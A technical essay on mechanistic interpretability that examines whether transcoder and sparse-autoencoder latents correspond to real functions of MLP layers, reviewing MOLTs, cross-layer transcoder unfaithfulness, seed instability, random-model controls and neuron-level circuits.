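On Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got their best results by mixing transforms of different ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. Each set of 31 transforms has about as many parameters as 2,600 transcoder latents.

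Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders of equal size on the middle layer of Haiku and compared their errors at the same L0. Each time they doubled the parameters, they also doubled the training steps, so compute rose fourfold. The largest transcoders had about 10 million latents and used 1,024 times the compute of the smallest runs, but the smallest MOLTs still gave a better combination of error and sparsity. The largest runs were five doublings above the smallest, so the smallest MOLTs had roughly 3,800 transforms and as many parameters as a transcoder with about 310,000 latents. Unlike the MOLTs, the transcoders also stopped improving much at the largest sizes, although the researchers say that poor tuning could be the reason.

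The result shows that the 10 million latents describe the layer inefficiently. The layer may still compute more than 3,800 functions, because a rank-512 transform can do many different things with different inputs. L0 also favours MOLTs, since it counts a rank-512 transform the same as a latent that writes one vector.

Comparing Jacobians is more informative about mechanism. For the 18-layer research model, Lindsey and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each replacement's Jacobian and the MLP layer's. At the same L0, MOLTs matched the layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. The transcoders' match seemed to get worse as they grew, while the MOLTs' match was more stable.

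L0 limits the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian, while a single active transform can respond along hundreds of directions. This explains part of the gap. But the limit is the same for narrow and wide transcoders with the same L0, so it doesn't explain why the wider ones did worse.

Splitting could explain it. In the digit example, suppose $a$ moves a tenth of the way along the circle from 6 to 7. The circular layer turns its output a tenth of the way from 5 to 6. In the lookup table, the latent for 6 + 9 is still the only active one, so the output still points exactly at 5 but becomes about 2% shorter. The table gives the right answer for every pair of digits but responds wrongly to small changes in the input. If wider transcoders divide computations into narrower pieces, they could reproduce the outputs better while matching the Jacobian less well.

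Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They haven't repeated the Jacobian comparison on Haiku or fully explored the choice of ranks. It is about as easy to tell when a transform is active as when a latent is, and they found one transform for Spanish text and another for full stops. It is harder to tell what a transform does. For example, a transform that was active on "France" carried the signal from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which seems redundant.

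A separate group reached a similar result with a related design, the mixture of decoders. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) gives each unit a full-rank linear map and shares parameters between the maps to keep the size manageable. These mixtures fitted MLP layers significantly better than transcoders at the same sparsity, and also better than skip transcoders. A skip transcoder applies one linear map to every input, so the advantage over it probably comes from using different maps in different contexts.

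### Narrow latents as real special cases

Some narrow latents may be steps that the model needs. Ameisen and colleagues argue that a layer which receives two digits separately can't detect their sum directly. Let $g(a, b)$ be the input to a latent before its nonlinearity. Since $g$ is a contribution from $a$ plus a contribution from $b$ and a constant,

$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4)$$

A latent for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the latent would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The same applies to a ReLU neuron. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the digits and representing their sum, and the lookup latents provide one.

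But the argument doesn't show that the intermediate step is a table. The 36 units of the circular method satisfy the same constraint, because each is active for many different sums. If only one latent may be active at a time, though, the constraint does force a transcoder to use all 100. Ameisen and colleagues say their latents may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation. They also point out that some important latents, such as those for sums beginning with 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles.

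There is also evidence that the model uses these latents' outputs consistently. Anthropic's researchers found that the latent for 6 + 9 is active in some academic citations. In one, the journal's volume number ended in 6 and the year before its first volume ended in 9, so the year of publication had to end in 5. Replacing this latent with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This shows that later layers use the same signal for written sums and citations. It is weaker evidence of how the MLP layer produced the signal, because a circular method could write the same vector.

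Splitting can also reveal real differences. In a study of a small one-layer model, Anthropic's researchers found one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, in a dictionary of 512 latents, and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three was mainly active on letters and another on digits. The digit latent promoted digits much less as the next token, because the model's tokeniser joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token is rarely followed by another.

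Splitting is more plausible when the task has more structure. Addition follows a rule, so a few shared units can replace a full table of sums. But no rule connects the name "Michael Jordan" to basketball, and a layer that stores thousands of such facts may need a separate condition for each. Its narrow latents could then correspond to separate computations rather than parts of a single one.

### Telling fragments from separate functions

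Researchers could test for splitting by checking which neurons produce each latent's output. On tokens where a latent is active, they can rank the neurons by how much each contributes along the latent's decoder vector. In the circular layer, the same 36 neurons produce the outputs of all 100 latents. In the random construction of Hänni and colleagues, which has 10,000 neurons and uses about 25 for each AND, two ANDs with a common input bit share only about one neuron, and other pairs usually share none. However, a layer could also spread unrelated functions densely over the same neurons, so researchers would have to compare the overlap between suspected fragments with the overlap between unrelated latents.

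The decoder vectors also suggest that one computation is split into many latents. The 100 latents for addition write in only ten directions, all in one plane. Michaud and colleagues note that when many latents divide up a simple continuous feature, neighbouring decoder vectors should be almost parallel. But a shared output isn't enough to show that latents share a computation. Latents for fifty basketball players may all promote "basketball" while depending on fifty unrelated names.

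Interventions on the original layer can help separate these cases. If a set of latents describes one function, switching off a neuron that helps compute that function should change the layer's output for many of the latents at once. Moving the input gradually from one latent's region to the next should also change the output smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues found a smooth change like this in Llama's predictions when they moved its activations from "Wednesday" to "Thursday". Those predictions depend on the rest of the model, so testing a single MLP layer would require measuring that layer's own output.

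Researchers would also need a way to choose which latents to test together. Searching for latents that activate together can miss fragments, so Bhalla and colleagues fit a statistical model that also detects pairs that activate together less often than chance would predict. On artificial data, the resulting groups matched the original shapes. If the latents in such a group also shared neurons, wrote in related directions and responded together to interventions, it would be reasonable to count them as one function. Fifty latents that share only the output "basketball" should still be counted as separate functions.

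## The view that the latents are products of the training method and data

On this view, the number of latents depends mostly on the transcoder's training method and data. A transcoder can split one function that the layer computes into several latents. It can also learn latents for things the layer doesn't compute at all, because the training text or the sparsity penalty favors them.

### A false latent in a layer that computes absolute values

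Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer whose mechanism is known exactly. It computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input with two ReLU neurons:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each neuron in the layer computes one function, so there is no superposition. In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. With a tanh penalty, the transcoder learned almost exactly the layer's own functions, one latent per neuron. With an L1 penalty, it tended to learn duplicates of these functions as well.

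Olah then made one input appear again and again in the training data:

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots, 0)$$

The layer treats $p$ like any other input. The transcoder, however, learned a new latent that adds

$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, this latent has an activation of 1 on $p$ and is off whenever the first three coordinates add up to 2 or less. It recognises $p$ and writes the right answer for $p$ in one step. Olah calls it a datapoint feature.

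The transcoder learns the false latent because of the sparsity penalty. The faithful solution needs three active latents on $p$, one for each nonzero coordinate, and the false latent alone replaces all three. The sum of the activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder vector, falls from 3 to $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$.

The three ordinary latents then have to stay off when $p$ appears. In Olah's trained transcoder, their reading directions had rotated so that they no longer responded to $p$. A latent that reads $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$ would do this, since the sum is zero on $p$ and equals $x_1$ when the other two coordinates are zero. But such a latent also wrongly becomes active when $x_2$ or $x_3$ is negative. The false latent therefore increases error on other inputs, and it helps overall only if $p$ is common enough.

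Olah says a transcoder can memorise an input that the layer has not memorised only if the input is repeated in the transcoder's training data and training pushes the activations to be sparse. When Olah varied both the repetition and the sparsity pressure, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. Olah measured memorisation by comparing how much a latent writes along $p$, scaled to length 1, with how much it writes along any one of the three coordinates. The false latent above scores $\sqrt3 - 1 \approx 0.73$, while an ordinary latent scores zero.

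Each repeated input could add another latent of this kind. The number would depend on the data and the width of the dictionary, and the layer would not limit it. Web text contains many repeated licences, menus and quotations, so ordinary transcoders meet both conditions. But language models train on similar text and memorise some of it. Olah points out that a latent for a repeated input is faithful if the model has also memorised that input. Examining the latent alone can't establish whether the model has done so.

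### Matching Jacobians, and why a perfect match may be wrong

The false latent gives the right output on $p$ but responds wrongly to small changes. If $x_1$ rises slightly, the layer raises only $y_1$, while the latent raises $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ together. On the first three coordinates, the two Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{T}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

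Olah's proposed remedy is to add the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{T}}\rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,K\,\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}v - J_{\mathrm{T}}v\rVert_2^2$$

The left side adds up the squared differences over all entries, which would take a great deal of computation for a real layer. The right side uses random vectors $v$ and takes little computation. With a suitable constant $K$, it gives the same value on average. In the example, the squared difference is 6. Changing the latent's weights can reduce it, but never below 2, because one active latent has a Jacobian of rank one and the layer's has rank three on these coordinates. The three ordinary latents reduce it to zero.

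Adding this term removed the false latent in Olah's experiment, although the ordinary latents for the first three coordinates stayed slightly rotated. A transcoder can also keep the L1 penalty low by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but still contribute a large slope. The tanh penalty discourages this because it is closer to a count of active latents. Olah describes the whole note as preliminary and advises low confidence in its claims.

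Olah recommends that a transcoder's Jacobian match the layer's more closely, but not perfectly, because he expects the layer's Jacobian to be blurred if the layer computes in superposition. Suppose one feature is active and ten neurons together compute it. The Jacobian should then have one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for other things that the same neurons help to represent (singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds along independent directions). Olah regards these small responses as an artefact of superposition that a transcoder needn't reproduce.

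The blur can be large. Take the random construction of Hänni and colleagues with 1,000 bits and 10,000 neurons, where each neuron reads about 50 bits and about 25 neurons share each AND. Suppose that two bits are on, that the neurons' writing directions are at right angles, and that neurons exactly at their threshold count as off. The layer's Jacobian then responds to every bit that any of the 25 active neurons reads. A transcoder with the correct AND latent responds only to the two bits that matter. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is

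$$\frac{25\times 2}{\sqrt{25\times 50}\,\sqrt{25\times 2}} = 0.2$$

even though the transcoder has found exactly the function that the layer was built to compute. Here the blur is stronger than in Olah's sketch: the largest singular value is about 12, and most of the other 24 lie between 6 and 8. Training for a perfect match would penalise the AND latents and favour copies of the neurons.

A poor match between Jacobians could therefore mean either that the latents are products of the transcoder's training, or that the layer computes in superposition and the transcoder leaves out the interference. Comparing two replacements for the same layer is more informative because the layer's interference is the same in both comparisons. For example, MOLTs matched an MLP layer's Jacobian better than transcoders did.

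### A transcoder that skips a step

A per-layer transcoder can't differ much from the model's mechanism, because it has to give the right output after each layer. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms that must agree on the contents of memory after every step, and so are probably the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders can differ more from the model's mechanism, because a latent in the first layer can write directly to the output of a later layer.

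*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows what can go wrong. The researchers built a two-layer model by hand to compute

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

for inputs of +1 or −1. (XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.) The first layer has four neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$, each of which detects one way for an XOR to be true. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up the four results and subtracts 1. It is active only if both XORs are true.

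The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer at once. A latent such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ can detect one of these inputs. The other four latents detected that one of the XORs was false.

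Cutting the connection between the layers destroys the real model's answer, but the cross-layer transcoder has no such connection. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same model did recover the second step, with second-layer latents that read only the four intermediate results. The example also shows that the number of latents can be a misleading sign of superposition. The cross-layer transcoder had twice as many live latents in the first layer as that layer has neurons, even though no neuron there does more than one job.

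The researchers attribute this to the sparsity penalty. Once a latent is active, writing to more layers doesn't increase the number of active latents. It does increase penalties that include the decoder's length, but not by much. If a latent writes equally strongly to four layers and the penalty uses the length of all four decoder vectors joined together, the penalty is twice that for writing to one layer, whereas four separate latents would incur four times the penalty.

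They looked for signs of the same effect in two language models. On GPT-2 small, they trained both kinds of transcoder with 10,000 latents per layer on 100 million tokens, aiming for an L0 of about 12 to 15. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly to make the comparison fair, had a similar L0 at every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, they traced which layers contributed to the most likely next token, using memorised passages, handwritten prompts and random sentences from the internet. Contributions built up steadily across the layers with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder. The Gemma transcoders came from different groups, so differences in their training could account for part of the gap.

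A case study on Gemma examined the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" in the real licence and shifted its predictions towards "-ing" forms such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one. The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer transcoder. Its latents suggested that the model simply looks up a memorised text, while the per-layer latents suggested that it uses general grammar with a few corrections from memory.

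Readers raised several objections when the researchers published the work online. One reader asked for inputs outside the 16 on which the transcoder and the model give different answers, since an unfaithful circuit matters mainly if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers liked the idea but replied that two different circuits can agree on every input, as two methods of multiplication do. Another reader said that a single layer can compute the whole function correctly, and that the licence example might show only that this cross-layer transcoder had missed a feature. The researchers answered that a transcoder is supposed to show how the model solves the task, and that the sparsity penalty encourages this kind of omission.

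A third reader had already tried one of the suggested remedies, penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, on transcoders for Qwen 3. It made little difference to how the active latents were spread over the layers. This is some evidence against the proposed cause, or at least against the decoder penalty being most of it. The researchers also concede that they don't know Gemma's real circuit. The model may actually look up the licence, in which case the grammar is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

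The problem is specific to cross-layer transcoders, so it affects the dictionaries for the 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not the per-layer counts for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. In the affected dictionaries, some latents assigned to early layers may represent computations that several layers carry out in sequence.

### Latents that change with the random seed

Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If a dictionary finds functions of the layer, training it with a new seed should produce much the same latents.

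In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this on SAEs, mostly ones trained on the outputs of MLP layers. The SAEs in each pair were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in the seed. An algorithm paired every latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once for encoder vectors and once for decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 latents were shared, and for a layer of Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, 42% were.

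Even if we count only the latents shared across seeds, they outnumber the neurons. The Llama layer has 14,336 neurons, and its SAE had about nine latents per neuron, of which 2.7 were shared. The Pythia layer has 3,072 neurons and about 4.5 shared latents per neuron. These are SAE latents, so even the shared ones may be features only of the representation and not of the MLP's computation.

People who think the layer computes the latents' functions can reply that each dictionary is too small to include them all, so each picks up a different sample. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, which allows a test of the simplest version of this reply. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others, because $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$, but about 35% were. Some latents therefore reappear nearly every time, while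 others almost never do. The layer could still produce this pattern if it computed a very long list of rare functions. The latents that reappeared in every run tended to be active more often, which fits this explanation, although some of the unmatched latents were active often too.

If the layer computed the latents' functions, wider dictionaries should overlap more, but the overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents. It also fell when more latents were active at once and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had more latents in common with one another than TopK SAEs did.

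Some of the disagreement seems to come from stopping training too early. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, followed three SAEs on Pythia-70M from 50 million to 1 billion training tokens. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. Among the latents in these two groups, the stable share rose from 15% to 76%. Among all latents, about 64% were stable at the end of training when 64 were active per token. With 256 active per token, only 3.4% were stable, and most latents had stopped activating.

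Longer training doesn't remove the disagreement entirely. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off, and was still around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

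Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents were also more often about surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. But they weren't just noise, because as a group they covered much the same directions with each seed, even though individual unstable latents did not reappear.

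Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with an artificial dataset. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined the last 20 features to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly with every seed. A latent for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. If part of a language model's activity has the same structure, dictionaries will reliably cover that region, but the latents within it will be arbitrary, so the number of latents is weak evidence of how many functions there are.

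Stability across seeds is also limited as evidence, because the SAEs in all three studies saw the same data in the same order, so the comparison shows only the influence of the starting weights. Olah's false latent for $p$ should recur with every seed, because the repeated input is always in the data. The fragments of a lookup table for addition could recur for the same reason. Lim and colleagues expected isolated latents to be the most stable, but found that latents with many close neighbours were. These neighbouring latents could be slices of one function just as easily as several related functions.

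### Random models and random directions

Changing the seed leaves the language model unchanged, but a more drastic control removes everything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. In another they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the model as it was before training. As a separate control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

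They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of all these models. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether the latent was active on highlighted tokens in new examples. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with noise scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest models.

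A dictionary can contain thousands of readable latents even if the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but don't settle which is right. The text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may create or strengthen such structure. The first explanation would fit their finding that latents in the randomised models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

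Other tests can distinguish trained models from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, and most of the stable latents disappeared, although the explanations could still score well. Shi and colleagues describe a study of models trained on chess games, where researchers can check the latents against the actual state of the board. They could reconstruct the board from SAE latents with a score of 0.85 for the trained model and 0.01 for a random one. Heap and colleagues' result therefore counts against using readability as evidence, but it doesn't imply that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

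A third control keeps the trained model and restricts what the SAE can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. In the first, the decoder vectors stayed fixed at random values, and in the second, the encoder vectors did. In the third, called soft-frozen, the decoder vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The main tests used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE and 500 million training tokens.

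| Test | Restricted SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from an explanation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The restricted SAEs come close on every test, but only the soft-frozen ones explain a high share of the variance, and training can still change their decoder vectors considerably. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to it. Two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so soft-frozen decoder vectors could move a long way towards real features. With fully frozen decoders or encoders, the explained variance fell to about 0.6, and scores for changing facts were also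 lower.

Shi and colleagues add that the frozen SAEs still train whatever isn't frozen, and that the test of changing facts hardly separates good from bad SAEs in the other layer and model that Korznikov and colleagues tried. They also cite an experiment on how GPT-2 small identifies who receives an object in a sentence, where SAEs with frozen random decoders were much worse than trained ones at controlling the model's answer. The comparison between frozen and trained SAEs shows that the usual scores are weak evidence for the latents' exact directions, but it doesn't show that those directions are random.

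Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. Although the SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0, they missed most of the features when some were much rarer than others, as in real text. In that case, four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

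### How far the SAE results apply to transcoders

Korznikov and colleagues say that their controls would work on transcoders, but they didn't run them on any and don't claim that the gaps would be the same. Heap and colleagues tested only SAEs on the residual stream, so neither study settles whether its results hold for transcoders. Random directions might do worse in a transcoder than in an SAE, because a transcoder has to predict the layer's output. But a random layer also makes many ANDs available by accident, so a transcoder trained on one could well have readable latents.

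*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared transcoders trained from different seeds by finding each latent's most similar latent in the other transcoder and averaging the similarities. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output, agreed much better than transcoders trained to preserve the model's final predictions. The training loss therefore affects which latents a transcoder finds. Agreement may also depend on the kind of latent, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that latents resembling individual neurons recur across seeds and match the layer's Jacobian far better than the others.

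The number of live latents seems to depend on training choices too. Shi and colleagues compared transcoders, on a four-layer language model, with a method that divides the model's weights into simple components. When they varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. But for both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, the number of live latents was higher at the larger of the two dictionary sizes tested, although both sizes may have been too small for the number to level off.

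### When training can identify the true features

The mathematical question underlying these results is whether the data determines the features. Features are identifiable if only one dictionary fits the data and meets the stated assumptions, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the latents.

Shi and colleagues describe a theorem that guarantees a certain kind of SAE recovers the true features if the activations are sparse combinations of those features and meet further conditions. It is unclear whether a language model's activations meet these conditions, and a latent with an obvious meaning doesn't show that they do.

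The negative results concern the training loss itself. According to one analysis that Shi and colleagues cite, the best possible SAE recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse. Another, which covers both SAE and transcoder losses, shows that different dictionaries can be equally good solutions. More data doesn't necessarily help. In one example, the data consist of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there are two features to find. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents balances error and sparsity better than the best dictionary of two, even with unlimited data. These results apply to particular models of the data and don't imply that every trained transcoder fails.

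Researchers can do more with an MLP layer than observe it on ordinary text, because they can feed it any input they like. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem for this situation. It concerns functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i \sigma_i(v_i\cdot x)$$

and shows that, under certain conditions, one can recover the directions $v_i$ by choosing inputs and observing the outputs, even if there are more directions than dimensions. Each output coordinate of a plain ReLU layer has this form, with the neurons' reading directions as the $v_i$. Jacobian matching uses the same kind of access, since it measures how the layer responds to changes that may never occur in the text.

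But for a plain layer, a method like this would recover the neurons. It would return 10,000 directions for the layer with 10,000 neurons and 499,500 ANDs, because describing that layer as computing ANDs is accurate only when few bits are on. A layer computes functions in superposition only on the sparse inputs it normally receives. A method for finding those functions therefore has to rely on the data, and risks learning things that are true only of the data.

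## Whether the layer's own neurons already explain its behaviour

An MLP layer's neurons produce its output, so they account for it exactly. They would explain the layer more usefully if a few strongly active neurons accounted for its effect on each token and each had one recognisable function. A transcoder's surplus latents would then not need to be functions of the layer. If the layer computes in superposition, each neuron should instead take part in many unrelated functions.

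Interpretability researchers have mostly assumed that such a list is impossible. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared SAE latents from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the model's neurons. For 82% of the latents, even the most closely related neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Fifty randomly chosen neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. But the latents describe the residual stream, which collects the outputs of many layers, so they need not have a counterpart in any one MLP layer.

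### Neurons on standard benchmarks

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) treats each neuron as a latent, with its writing direction as the decoder vector. The paper compares neurons, SAEs and transcoders on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for dictionaries. It also tests keeping only the ten largest neuron activations on each token. The table gives scores for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The layer has 9,216 neurons, and the SAE and the transcoder each have about 16,000 latents.

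| Test | All neurons | Ten largest | Transcoder | SAE | Neurons of a random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from an explanation | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Detecting a named concept | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Separating two correlated concepts | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Share of variance explained | 1 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1 |

On the first two tests, the neurons come close to the dictionaries. The SAE has a clear lead only in separating correlated concepts, such as gender and profession, and the researchers found that score unstable. But those first two tests can't show much about what the layer computes, because a model with random weights does nearly as well on them. The ten largest activations are about as easy to explain as transcoder latents, but they account for only 16% of the output's variance.

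One of the researchers also inspected 50 units of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a recognisable pattern in 14 neurons, 15 SAE latents and 27 transcoder latents. The transcoder's lead came mostly from latents for surface patterns, such as a particular word. For broader concepts, the counts were 8 neurons, 9 SAE latents and 11 transcoder latents.

Ye and colleagues then compared the transcoder's decoder vectors with the neurons' writing directions. Only 3.2% of the latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with at least one neuron, and 66% had no similarity above 0.3 with any neuron. The transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the layer doesn't have. The researchers could not distinguish between these two explanations with their data.

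### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Neurons can be readable without mattering to the model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons matter in subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". They tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on four sentence patterns. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to search for a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

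They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb form, left the top contributors unchanged, and fixed all the others at their average activations. The model kept nearly all of its preference with only about 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons in its 32 MLP layers left unchanged. When they instead fixed those 200 at their averages and left the rest unchanged, the preference almost disappeared.

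Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller than circuits made of neurons. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as the baseline, which takes about 100 times as many units as using the neurons. Arora and colleagues also estimated contributions differently, treating the model's nonlinearities as fixed multipliers for the given input, and found smaller circuits than the usual method does. Ameisen and colleagues had included neurons in their comparison, but selected them by how active they were rather than by how much they contributed to the answer.

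A second task used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this example, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large effect. They chose 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of the task's 50 questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

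These results show that neurons are a workable unit for tracing behaviour, but a layer that computes in superposition can also have small circuits. In the layer with 10,000 neurons and 499,500 ANDs, a task that depended on one AND would need only about 25 neurons, each of which also helps compute more than a thousand other ANDs. To tell whether a small circuit computes in superposition, researchers have to check what its neurons do on unrelated text. The study also compared neurons only with SAEs, so it leaves open how they compare with transcoders.

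### Latents that match a neuron

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski made that comparison for 13 public transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. The models belong to the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and all have gated neurons, so they first had to decide what counts as a match. Let $g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$. When $g$ is large, the gate passes it on almost unchanged, so the neuron's activation and its gradient are roughly

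$$a \approx g\,u, \qquad \nabla a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{in}}$$

Nearly all strong activations have a positive $g$, while $u$ is positive about as often as it is negative. If $g$ and $u$ are of similar size, a positive activation grows fastest along $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{in}}$ and a negative one along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{in}}$. Each neuron therefore provides two candidate features. One reads along the sum and writes along $w_{\text{out}}$, and the other reads along the difference and writes along $-w_{\text{out}}$. An MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and therefore 20,480 candidates.

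A latent is a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 (or 0.7 in some measurements) with the same candidate. Such matches don't happen by chance, because among 20,480 random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions, the closest to a given vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features form a separate cluster.

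The table gives results for layers two thirds of the way through each model, with a threshold of 0.6. The share of activations is the fraction of latent activations, over many tokens, that come from neuron features.

| Model | Candidates | Latents | Neuron features | Share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13,824 | 262,000 | 15,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20,480 | 262,000 | 23,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
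| Gemma 3 12B | 30,720 | 262,000 | 41,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43,008 | 262,000 | 97,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 34,816 | 164,000 | 19,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28,672 | 33,000 | 13,000 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28,672 | 131,000 | 21,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

In all seven dictionaries, neuron features are a minority of the latents but account for more than half of the activations. In Gemma 3 4B, about 47 latents are active on an average token, and about 30 of them are neuron features. The average neuron feature is active on about one token in 770, compared with one in 9,000 for the other live latents. The transcoder for the 27-billion-parameter model has more than two neuron features per candidate neuron, so some neuron features are copies or slices of the same neuron.

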